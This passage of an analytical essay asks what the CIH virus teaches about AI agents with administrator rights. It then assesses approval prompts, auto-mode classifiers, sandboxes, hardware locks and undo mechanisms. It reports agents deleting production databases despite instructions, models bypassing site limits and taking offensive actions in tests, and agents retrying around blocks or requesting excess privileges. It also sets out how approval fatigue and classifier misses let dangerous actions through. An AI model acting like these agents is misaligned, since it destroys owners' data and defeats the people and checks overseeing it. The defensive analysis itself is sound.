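For the argument from CIH, the pattern of getting around barriers matters more than the damage. The agent at PocketOS also got around a barrier, as did the one on Shlegeris's home network. A model trained to finish its task treats a restriction on a website much like one in a test environment. With system-level permission, it might get past a restriction by altering a disk or a firmware setting.

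Anthropic considers these actions much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September 2026, in which its models acted against real systems during hacking exercises. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned exercises and did not try to hide what they did. In some cases they tried to stop. But when researchers altered one record to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

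Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for hacking, but it is less reassuring about recklessness in general, since PocketOS had asked only for routine work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that, after the October findings, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

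### How often does this happen?

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases of AI agents causing damage with no attacker involved. Incident reports like these don't show how often agents cause damage because, as with firmware updates, nobody counts the jobs that go well. The 188 cases would be a terrible record if agents had done 1,000 tasks, but an excellent one if they had done a billion. Cyera sells products that monitor AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

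The failure rate for the televisions can't be calculated reliably, because estimates of the number of users differ and nobody has published a count of the failed sets. Gathin gave a figure of a few thousand users in two days, while Mehta (2026), in *Fed up with ads and bloatware on your smart TV?*, wrote of hundreds of owners removing advertisements this way. If three sets had failed for good, the rate would be one in 1,000 with 3,000 users, but one in 100 with 300.

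Agents routinely write to devices. Espressif, which makes microcontrollers for connected products, teaches developers to have an agent build software, write it to the chip's flash memory and read the log. It warns in its course that a successful write and the expected log messages don't prove that a light came on, so the developer has to look at the board and tell the agent. Probably thousands of these writes succeed for every failure that gets reported, but there is no public count.

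Some failures also go unreported. A person who loses an afternoon's work may restore it and tell no one, and a company may stay quiet to protect its reputation. Anthropic's October report described episodes the company had not previously disclosed, and the police department that received the false tip could hardly have known that an AI model had written it. Lemkin and Crane both had an audience and a reason to complain publicly. The published cases therefore lean toward dramatic losses at small companies whose founders post online.

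Some reports may also be wrong. Several each rest on a single anonymous post, and the main evidence is often the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote a confession, but a language model can write a convincing explanation without any reliable record of its reasons. Claude's explanation of the wiped Mac is stronger evidence because it cited a command in the log, which the owner could check.

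Administrators deleted production databases by mistake long before they had agents, but most of those accidents also went unreported, so there is no good human baseline for comparison. An agent that makes fewer such mistakes per task than a tired engineer could still cause more in total, because it works faster and people give it far more to do.

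## Does a malicious virus tell us anything about an agent that means no harm?

Chen wanted CIH to do damage, while most people who give an agent administrator rights just want a job done. That difference matters when explaining why the virus wrote garbage to the BIOS chip, but not when explaining why the chip accepted the garbage or why the owner couldn't get the old contents back.

### Which likenesses count

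Philosophers have proposed tests for arguments by analogy like this one. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the basic form of these arguments. Two things are alike in some known ways and one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too.

Counting the similarities between two cases doesn't show whether one is a good guide to the other. In an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that gives no reason to think that lines of the same length do.

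In 1966, Mary Hesse required an analogy to have a causal connection between the features the two cases share and the further feature being inferred. She also rejected an analogy if the new case was known to lack something essential to that connection. Bartha considers both conditions a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin correctly predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve properties with laboratory electricity, though he knew of no cause linking those properties to the attraction. What counts as essential also depends on the conclusion being drawn. Bartha instead spells out how the outcome came about in the known case, then looks for any difference in the new case that would break the connection.

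CIH wrote bad data to the BIOS chip. Nothing blocked the write or checked the data, and the PC had no other copy to start from, so the owner couldn't repair it with software. The damage didn't depend on Chen's motive, since a program that wrote the same data by mistake would have left the same dead PC. NIST's BIOS guidelines (Cooper et al.) require protection against "unintended or malicious modification".

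CIH shows what can happen after a bad write to an unprotected chip. It is almost no evidence of how often an agent would make one, because motive affects how often bad writes happen and Chen programmed CIH to make them.

Knowing why a system escaped CIH also helps in judging its defences. Redmond Channel Partner's *CIH May Return on Monday* (1999), published three days before the strike, pointed out that Windows 3.x couldn't spread CIH because it couldn't run Windows 95 programs. Windows 3.x separated programs even less than Windows 95 did, so its escape is not evidence of good security. Windows NT could run such programs and still stopped the virus, which is much better evidence that separating programs works as a defence.

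### Four likenesses

The most important similarity between CIH and a well-meaning agent is write access. CIH could change the disk and the firmware, and an agent with system-level permissions may be able to do the same. If the firmware chip has no lock, signature check or spare copy, the agent could cause the same damage by mistake.

Speed affects how much is lost before anyone can step in. The owner of an infected PC had no time to react, and neither did PocketOS, whose database disappeared in nine seconds. But firmware damage is just as hard to repair when it happens slowly, so a BIOS that took an hour to overwrite would be equally unusable.

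Identical copies of a program can cause damage at the same time. Every copy of a CIH variant had the same trigger date, though differences in hardware protected many of the PCs. Agents built on one model share its weaknesses. Hardware differences may protect less against their mistakes, because an agent would normally use the manufacturer's update program, which is made for the device. But agents do different jobs at different times, and most of the known accidents have each affected one owner. CrowdStrike's outage was so large because one faulty file reached millions of computers within 78 minutes. A new model version or a shared instruction could in principle make many agents fail at once in a similar way.

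Arrival through trusted channels is the weakest of the four similarities. Besides the infected IBM computers, Tom's Hardware's *Chernobyl virus turned 27 today* mentions infected copies of Back Orifice 2000, a remote-control program, handed out at the hacker conference DEF CON in July 1999. In both cases, CIH reached people who would never have knowingly let it in. An agent's owner, by contrast, installs it on purpose and chooses what it can access. The similarity would matter if someone had tampered with the agent before delivery, but that is a different problem from the agent making a mistake.

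### What the agent has that CIH lacked

*Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, a 1990s paper by the antivirus researcher Bontchev, collects reasons why people objected even to a virus with a useful purpose. Even without malice, a virus's author can't control where it goes, can't test it on every system it will reach, and can't recall the copies after finding a bug. Bontchev observed that almost all viruses had serious bugs, and some did damage their authors never intended.

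Most of the problems Bontchev raised about viruses are smaller for an agent. It runs where someone has put it, the owner can stop it, and the developer can replace the model. It will still run on computers where nobody has tested it, so his worry about incompatible systems remains. He also objected that a virus changes other people's data without permission. That isn't a problem on the owner's own PC, but PocketOS's customers never agreed to give an agent access to their bookings.

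Welchia falls somewhere between CIH and an agent because its purpose was good but its access was unauthorized. It was a worm, a program that spreads by itself across a network, and it broke into Windows computers through a security hole to close that hole. Seltzer (2008), in *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea*, calls it the most famous attempt at a helpful worm. Schneier on Security's *Benevolent Worms* (2008) objects that such worms patch people's machines without their consent. An agent's owner has agreed to its access, so the question is whether a particular action is a good idea.

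Unlike CIH, an agent can also follow its owner's instruction to leave the firmware alone, and it can compare model numbers, read the release notes, or stop and ask. Some of its useful work may require firmware updates, including ones that fix security holes, so a ban on all firmware writes would leave those holes open.

Instructions help only if the agent follows them, which Replit's agent did not when it deleted a database during a code freeze. Correcting an agent after it corrupts firmware may prevent a repeat but doesn't restore the firmware. If an attacker misleads an agent, the difference in motive between the agent and a malicious virus largely disappears, because the agent then uses its owner's authority for a destructive purpose.

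### Past malware in AI policy

Nobody seems to have published a detailed argument from CIH to AI agents, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses an earlier case, the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wanted to count the computers on the internet. His program copied itself far more than he intended, and he couldn't stop it. Within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of the machines on the internet.

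Morris wasn't trying to destroy anything, so his worm matches a mistaken agent's motive better than CIH does. It is a worse match for the agent's authority, because he had no permission to run his program on other people's computers. It is also less useful for understanding repair, because the problem, according to Bontchev, was that the copies used up so much of the machines' capacity.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends building safety into AI systems early, based on the history of the internet. Researchers had known about the internet's weaknesses long before 1988, but policymakers responded to individual incidents, and the weaknesses became part of the commercial internet. The report also acknowledges that AI developers can test their systems in isolation and have more control over their release.

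CIH supports a milder version of this lesson. PC makers did eventually close the BIOS security hole, but owners had to wait more than a decade, until the move to UEFI gave PC makers another chance to change the early design.

### The same defences against a virus and an agent

An analogy can be useful even where it breaks down. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz answers the common objection that the two technologies are too different by arguing that it is useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The defences against CIH can be examined in the same way, by asking why one that worked against the virus might fail with an AI agent that means no harm.

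| Defence | Does it stop a CIH-type virus? | Does it stop a mistaken agent with administrator rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of programs from the system's core | Yes, if the virus runs as an ordinary program | No, because an administrator can change the system and its disks |
| Signed updates, with a lock against other writes | Yes for the BIOS, no for the disk | It stops corrupt firmware, but not a genuine update that is wrong for the machine, and it doesn't protect the disk |
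| Physical write-protect switch on the BIOS | Yes for the BIOS, if the switch works and is on | The same, until someone turns it off for an update |
| Recovery copy | No, but the owner can repair the damage if the virus couldn't reach the copy | The same, though the machine may not recognise a genuine but unsuitable update as damage |

The biggest change is in the first row. Separation stopped CIH completely on Windows NT, but it does little against an agent with administrator rights. In its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix, Microsoft promises to keep programs without administrator rights out of the kernel, but it makes no such promise about administrators, who "can disable security features" and uninstall security updates. The exception is the Secure Kernel, a separate protected core, which Microsoft does defend against administrators. But an agent with administrator rights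 can erase a disk without attacking any kernel, because Windows provides administrators with tools for that.

A physical write-protect switch blocks firmware writes whether they come from a virus or a well-meaning agent. A lock controlled by software is weaker. The British antivirus company Dr Solomon's wrote in a statement published by ITWeb that such locks were easy to get around in CIH's time, and an agent may have permission to release one. But even physical protection must be turned off during an update, which is when an agent is most likely to install the wrong firmware.

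The defences that carry over best are therefore those that apply regardless of who is acting. Separation is not one of these, because it gives a trusted program more freedom than an untrusted one. Keeping out unauthorised programs was enough to stop CIH, but it would not stop the agent in the table, which already has authorised access.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows where the firmware came from, but not that installing this version on this machine is wise.

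*RFC 9124*, a 2022 Internet Engineering Task Force document on firmware updates for connected devices, describes how a signed update can go wrong. Suppose a maker signs the firmware for two of its products with the same key. If someone sends one product's firmware to the other, the signature is valid and the device may install it. The fault may be minor if the products are similar, but the device will probably stop working if they are very different.

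The *RFC 9124* example involves an attacker, but an agent could do the same thing accidentally by choosing the wrong file from a download page. The IETF's remedy is for each device to check that an update is meant for its exact maker, model, and hardware and software versions. It recommends unique identifiers rather than product names because two companies might sell products under the same name in different parts of the world.

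A compatibility check would catch the wrong file, but not an update that fits the device and is bad for its owner. The IETF gives the example of a manufacturer removing a feature that the owner's safety system depends on. The new firmware is genuine, made for that device, and possibly free of bugs, but installing it could make the system unsafe. Only someone who knows how the owner uses the device can see the problem.

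The IETF also recommends testing updates before sending them out, because they can accidentally damage devices. Even an update with a valid signature needs these tests, which an agent could run, perhaps more patiently than a person.

### Didn't device makers already solve this?

One could object that CIH shows the need for better devices and has little to do with controlling agents. PC makers closed the hole with signed firmware updates and write locks, without restricting which programs could have administrator rights. On a modern PC with these protections, an agent that tried to write garbage to the BIOS would fail just as CIH would. Protecting the device also works against viruses, attackers and careless owners, so it is probably the best single defense against CIH's firmware attack.

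NIST's BIOS guidelines don't cover the disk, where most of CIH's victims suffered their losses and agents have done much of their damage. Many cheaper devices lack the protections the guidelines call for, and the Polish energy sites had a signature check that nobody had switched on.

The protections also include rules for people. Under the IETF's scheme, a device can require one party to confirm that the firmware is genuine and another to approve it for use on a particular network. Cooper and colleagues advise organisations that sign their own updates to split control of the signing key among several people, so that no single insider can approve an update. They also recommend keeping a "golden master image" of every approved BIOS in secure offline storage. Device makers solved the problem of unauthorised writes and left owners to decide which authorised writes to make.

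### Can one case from 1999 say anything about frequency?

We can learn hardly anything from a malicious virus about an agent that means no harm. Hatz cites the "n=1 problem", the difficulty of drawing general conclusions from a single history. Bartha distinguishes between showing that an idea deserves investigation and showing how probable it is. CIH can show that accidents by agents deserve investigation, but not how probable they are.

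CIH doesn't show how often a well-meaning agent would damage a computer by mistake, which limits the precautions it can justify. Suppose a company has 10,000 PCs, an agent updates the firmware on each of them once a year, and a ruined motherboard costs $500 to replace. If one update in 100,000 ruins a motherboard, the company can expect to lose about $50 a year. If one in 100 does, the expected loss is $50,000. Having a technician check every update, at $5 each, would also cost $50,000 a year. Even if the technician caught every mistake, the checks would only break even at the higher rate and would lose money at the lower one.

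The company can't learn from CIH which rate is closer to the truth. The calculation also leaves out lost work and the chance that one bad update ruins thousands of PCs at once, which could justify spending more. The company needs much less evidence to justify a cheap precaution. If an agent never has to update firmware, removing its permission to do so costs almost nothing and makes sense even at a very low failure rate.

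### Are the accidents better precedents?

For most purposes, the mistakes of CrowdStrike and Canonical are closer precedents for an agent's mistakes than Chen's attack is. Someone who wants to know how an authorised program comes to do damage should start with those mistakes and with accidents involving agents.

CIH is still useful as evidence of what happens after the damage is done, because the accidents that reached firmware affected far fewer machines. Under Bartha's guidelines, a conclusion carries more weight when several analogies support it. Both the virus and the accidents support the claim that software can leave a device in a state its owner can't repair.

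The known cases don't support every part of the worry about agents. None combines an authorised program, an honest mistake, and ruined firmware on a very large number of machines, so anyone who predicts that outcome is combining features of different cases.

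## Do permission boundaries prevent this kind of damage?

A good permission boundary prevents this kind of damage, but in most incidents so far, nobody had set the boundary that would have helped, or somebody had switched it off. Replit's agent had access to the live database, the PocketOS token worked far beyond the test environment, and the developer who lost his D: drive had turned off approval prompts.

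People use five main kinds of control, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. A written instruction isn't a true permission boundary, because only the model enforces it.

| Control | Who enforces it | How it fails by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The model | The model overlooks it, misreads it or puts the task first |
| Approval prompt | The program running the agent, and the person who answers | The person approves out of habit or has turned the prompts off |
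| Automatic check | A second model | It misjudges what the user agreed to, or the action never reaches it |
| Restricted account or sandbox | The operating system or cloud provider | The account can do more than the job requires |
| Hardware lock | A physical switch, and a person at the machine | Someone leaves it open, or opens it for the wrong update |

### Telling the agent not to

Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was only an instruction, and the agent deleted the database anyway. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides on controlling agents, points out that the agent still had real credentials. The same credentials worked for both the test and live databases. A few lines of ordinary code that rejected any change to the live database would have enforced the freeze regardless of the model's output.

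The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, makes the same recommendation. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the organisation should block its access to the tool, which is more reliable than a prompt telling the agent not to use it. A limit in the system also applies to every user, even when their prompts differ.

Instructions are still worth writing because they can express limits that permissions can't. No operating system has a setting for "don't touch the files my colleague is working on". But instructions shouldn't be the only safeguard against an agent damaging a disk.

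### Asking a person each time

With approval prompts, the program that runs the agent shows the user each risky command and executes it only if the user agrees. The weakness is that people who see too many prompts stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026.

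A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. The testers did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that did no harm if approved. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about.

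Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also ran its automatic check on the same commands, and the check blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

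The testers were working on someone else's project, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, since an agent that interrupts people less gets more work done. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large, and the decline over a session is what you would expect from fatigue.

Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice also allows any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. When the user's account has the authority to erase the disk, broad settings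 like these roughly amount to letting the agent do so without asking, although nobody explicitly chose that.

Users pay attention to some approval requests. When Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual commands. Part of the difference may be that people often reject a harmless plan because they want to improve it. Still, the gap suggests that reviewers do better with a few meaningful decisions than with hundreds of small ones.

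UT Austin teaches a stricter form of approval, in which the user approves one exact action rather than a goal. Applied to a firmware update, it would work like this:

1. The agent prepares the update without installing it. It lists the exact PC, the current firmware version, and a fingerprint of the new file, which changes if anyone alters the file.
2. A program checks that the PC exists, that the file is meant for that model, and that the agent may request this kind of update.
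3. A person approves that request. The approval works once and expires after, say, 15 minutes.
4. Just before writing, the program checks again that nothing has changed. If the file or the PC is different, the approval is void.
5. Afterwards, the program records what actually happened by checking the PC, since the agent's own report isn't reliable evidence.

This procedure would catch an agent that got approval for one file and then installed another, but not a person who approved the wrong file. It also takes far too long to use for every command, so it makes sense only for the few that could do lasting damage.

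### Letting a second model check

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used auto mode by default, which replaces most prompts with an automatic check. The check is a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. It works in stages, as Anthropic describes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately.
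2. Edits to files inside the current project also go ahead, because the user can review them with version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is set to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning through it.
5. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks the user.

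Very broad user rules, like the ones for Python, don't apply in auto mode because they would let commands skip the check.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4%. The quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5%. In 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted, the full check missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

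In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. People misread each other's instructions in the same way. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the classifier's prompt that fixes this problem without making the classifier worse overall.

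The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This keeps the agent's explanations from influencing its decisions, but it also means the classifier can't check many of the facts. Suppose a user asks for a BIOS update, and the agent misreads the PC's model number and chooses the wrong file. The classifier would probably allow the installation, because the user asked for an update and the agent is installing one.

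Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks:

- **Real sessions.** Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.
- **Misleading instructions.** Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other content. None of its 720 attempts worked against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% worked against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks at all, so the models themselves deserve most of the credit.
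- **Ambiguous requests.** In a separate test of 128 ambiguous scenarios, described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the check missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

The error rate also depends on how often the agent retries. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried three versions of a dangerous action would succeed about 43% of the time. The real rate is probably lower, since a classifier that detects the first attempt will often detect the next. But agents look for ways around restrictions, so a limit on repeated blocks is sensible.

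Auto mode has prevented some serious accidents. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 running units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode's check flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own testers caught little, but a person who reviews one important request a day is much better placed to notice a problem than someone answering fifty prompts in an afternoon. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also recommended running the agent in an isolated environment.

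### Taking the permission away

If an agent's account can't write to the firmware, the operating system blocks the command whether the agent is mistaken, hijacked or too eager, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone's judgment at the moment of the action. A sandbox similarly limits the agent to certain files and services. The same kind of separation stopped CIH on Windows NT.

At PocketOS, a token limited to the test environment would have made the deletion fail, with no change to the prompt or the model.

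Restricted accounts usually fail because their permissions are still too broad. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a company gives an agent broad write access to the file system so it can easily install security updates on company devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group then asks the agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

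Agents can also ask for too much access themselves. In another incident Anthropic reported, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The automatic check caught the mismatch.

Administrators give agents excess permissions mainly for convenience. They have to change a sandbox's settings every time the agent needs another tool, and Anthropic notes that any task requiring access to the network or the main computer breaks the isolation. An administrator who has to change the settings repeatedly will be tempted to allow everything.

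An agent can still be useful under these restrictions. Dayos, a Singapore automation company featured in IMDA's framework, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos says the agent handles 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it finds the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It isn't allowed to touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and changes to live systems.

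Sometimes the missing permission boundary is on someone else's system. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The user could have told the assistant not to remove anyone, but the gym's booking system should have blocked the removal.

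Account restrictions can't block the bad actions of a given kind while allowing the good ones. An agent that must install firmware needs permission to do so, and that permission also lets it install the wrong version. Walklate had to give Claude control of his 3D printer's startup files because he wanted it to repair them. When a task requires a dangerous action, the owner needs another check or a way to recover.

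### A lock that needs a person

A hardware lock, such as the write-protect jumper on some older PCs, is the strongest boundary because software can't turn it off. A device might instead require someone to press a button during the update, much as NIST's guidelines allow certain repairs only with a person physically present. A firmware lock doesn't protect the disk, though, and it doesn't protect the firmware either if someone leaves it off.

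The person at the machine may also open the lock because the agent asked. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, warn that "confident, polished explanations" have led people to approve harmful actions. A technician who trusts the agent's choice of firmware will approve the update even if the agent has chosen the wrong file.

Hardware locks also make updates slow, because someone has to visit each machine. If each visit takes ten minutes, updating 5,000 PCs would take more than 800 hours. A hardware lock therefore suits equipment that rarely needs updates and would be expensive to lose, such as the controller of a heating plant. It is a poor fit for office laptops that receive several firmware updates a year.

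### What governments and security groups recommend

The joint guidance that the six national cybersecurity agencies published in May 2026 comes closest to addressing the problem of CIH. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval where mistakes could do serious harm, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records" (network egress means sending data out of the network). They also advise organisations to give agents the minimum permissions and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Until the technology matures, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

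The guidance doesn't mention firmware. A firmware update would presumably count as a high-impact action if a failed update could disable the machine, but the organisation has to work that out for itself.

The agencies also want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. It's unclear whether auto mode satisfies this. Anthropic writes the general rules and the user can add to them, but a model decides whether they cover a particular command. The agencies recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy, so they seem to accept automatic checks as an extra layer, though they wouldn't accept them as a replacement for human approval of high-impact actions.

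Singapore's framework is more explicit about irreversible actions. IMDA recommends human approval for them, citing "permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments" as examples. If the agent can't reach the person who should approve, the system should refuse the action. That rule matters for agents that work overnight, when a system could easily treat silence as consent.

IMDA also suggests checking whether approval still works. If people almost never reject an action, or answer very quickly, they may be approving without reading. By that standard, the 3% rejection rate for Claude Code's prompts would have been a warning sign even without the experiment.

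OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its list for AI agents in December 2025. The list, by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, includes the misuse of legitimate tools, the abuse of identities and privileges, and people's excessive trust in agents. They class the Replit deletion as a "rogue agent" case. That label emphasises the model's behaviour, but Replit's later fix, separating the databases, would have helped regardless of why the model acted as it did.

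Companies that sell platforms for agents supply some of the controls. On one of Amazon's cloud services, for example, a developer can make an agent pause before a particular action and pass the details to the application, which asks the user for confirmation. Amazon says the developer still has to build the part of the application that asks. Microsoft warns that an agent can be "working as designed" and still do something a person would probably not have approved, because its permissions were too broad.

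None of these documents is a law, so a company can ignore their advice without breaking any rule, although a court or an insurer might ask why it did.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Every check costs something, so it isn't sensible to require one for every action. A check is worth having if

chance of an error × share of errors caught × loss from an error > cost of the check

Suppose an agent is about to update the firmware on one PC. In this invented example, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the update it has chosen will ruin the motherboard, a careful reviewer would catch 90% of such mistakes, and a new board costs $600. The review saves an average of 0.0001 × 0.9 × $600, or about 5 cents, so it isn't worth doing if the reviewer's time costs $2.

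Now suppose the agent sends the same update to 5,000 PCs at once, and a bad update would ruin them all. The potential loss is $3 million. The review still costs $2, but it saves an average of $270 because it now protects 5,000 PCs, each at the same risk as before. With these figures, the review saves more than it costs when the update goes to at least 38 PCs.

The reviewer in this example is much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment. At their catch rate of 13.6%, the review would still save about $41, well above its cost. Even a tired reviewer who catches 5% would save $15. Human approval can therefore be worthwhile for a large rollout even if it usually fails.

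An automatic check can make sense for a single PC because it is cheap. If a check costs 1 cent and wrongly blocked actions add an average of 0.4 cents in wasted time, it would pay for itself by catching about a quarter of the mistakes. It is unclear whether it would catch that many wrong firmware files, because Anthropic's figures are for other kinds of dangerous action.

The formula covers each check separately and leaves out how prompts affect one another. A prompt for a trivial action takes a few seconds to answer, and it also makes people a little less likely to notice an important prompt later. This is a good reason to remove prompts that don't pass the test, even if each seems harmless.

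The formula also needs the probability of an error, which nobody knows for firmware updates by agents, and the loss in dollars, which is hard to estimate for files with no other copy.

### The value of waiting

An organisation can also wait before taking an action. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why waiting can be valuable, using the example of developing a natural area. If the developer might learn more later and can't restore the area, developing it now gives up the chance to use that information. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

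The same reasoning applies to firmware updates. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an update is worth $10 per PC if it works, but has a 1% chance of being faulty and ruining a $600 motherboard. Waiting a week would reduce the benefit by 50 cents, but by then other users' experience will show whether the update is faulty.

- **Updating now** is worth an average of $3.90 per PC, which is 99% of $10 minus 1% of $600.
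- **Waiting a week** is worth about $9.40, which is 99% of $9.50. If the update turns out to be faulty, the organisation skips it and loses nothing.

Updating now looks like a good decision on its own, because $3.90 is more than zero. But waiting is much better.

The result depends on the damage being hard to undo. If restoring a PC's old firmware cost $5, updating now would be worth $9.85 and there would be no reason to wait. The result also depends on new information arriving during the wait, because an organisation that waits a week and learns nothing loses 50 cents per PC.

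Waiting can be the wrong choice for an urgent security update. In this example, it is the wrong choice if the delay costs more than about $6 per PC, which could easily happen when attackers are already using the security hole.

A delay can also protect against an agent's mistakes if someone checks for them in that time. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives a customer time to notice that a database is missing. An agent that works through its tasks in seconds doesn't naturally pause, so someone has to build in a delay.

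## Can an agent's actions be made reversible?

A delay gives the owner time to notice a mistake, but that only helps if someone can still restore what the agent changed. Software can usually restore files and databases easily if somebody has set it up beforehand. Firmware is harder to restore because the machine needed for the repair may no longer start.

### Snapshots, undo actions and trial copies

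Engineers have three main techniques for making an agent's actions reversible. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a program that sits between an agent and its tools. One of its examples is an agent that corrects records in an online database and saves a report of its changes in a local file.

**A snapshot before the action.** A snapshot is a saved copy of a system at one moment. Planarian keeps the agent's programs and files in a sandbox. Between two of the agent's commands, it pauses the programs, saves the files and the contents of working memory, then resumes the programs. To go back, it stops the programs, restores the saved files and memory, and restarts from there. It saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, and does much of the saving while the model computes its next step. On system administration tasks, taking a snapshot after every command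 added about 1% to the total time, while full copies added 20%.

**An inverse or compensating action afterwards.** A snapshot of the sandbox doesn't include the online database. Restoring only the sandbox would remove the report and leave the database changed. Planarian therefore handles each database change in three steps:

1. It saves the rows that the request will change or delete.
2. It makes the change.
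3. It records which rows are new.

The database treats these steps as one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. To go back, Planarian undoes the changes from newest to oldest, restoring the old rows and deleting the new ones. This is an inverse action, because it restores the earlier contents. Some services allow only compensation, such as cancelling a flight for a fee. Planarian rejects any request it cannot undo. The prototype supports only database requests.

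An agent can try its actions on a copy, and the owner keeps the result only if it is good. Planarian can turn one snapshot into several sandboxes, so the agent can try a different approach in each. It blocks the sandboxes from writing to the online database unless the database service can make a separate copy too, because otherwise one trial would change the data for all the others.

The model's record of events must also match the restored computer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that rewinding the chat does not restore the files. An abandoned attempt can also keep affecting the model, because some AI services store their processing of a conversation for reuse. In 25 of 63 audited cases, this stored data changed a later decision even though the new request no longer contained the abandoned text. Clearing and rebuilding the stored data fixed every case.

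Some memory of a failure is useful, though. Planarian and *AgentRewind* (2026) restore the computer but give the model information about what went wrong, so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

### Where the idea came from

In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described "sagas", which split a long transaction into steps and give each step a compensating action to run if a later step fails. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses the same idea to classify agents' actions.

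*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions two methods from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In *Leave no Trace*, from 2017, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained a robot's software both to do a task and to return to its starting position. If the software predicted that it couldn't return, it abandoned the attempt. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues later proposed a penalty based on "relative reachability", under which an agent loses points if it rules out situations that would have stayed possible had it done nothing. For example, an agent that breaks a vase is penalized for ruling out every future in which the vase is whole.

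These methods suit simulations, where a program can fail thousands of times. An agent that tried updates on real motherboards to learn which updates are harmful would ruin some of the boards. Newer systems mostly rely on undo rules that someone has written in advance.

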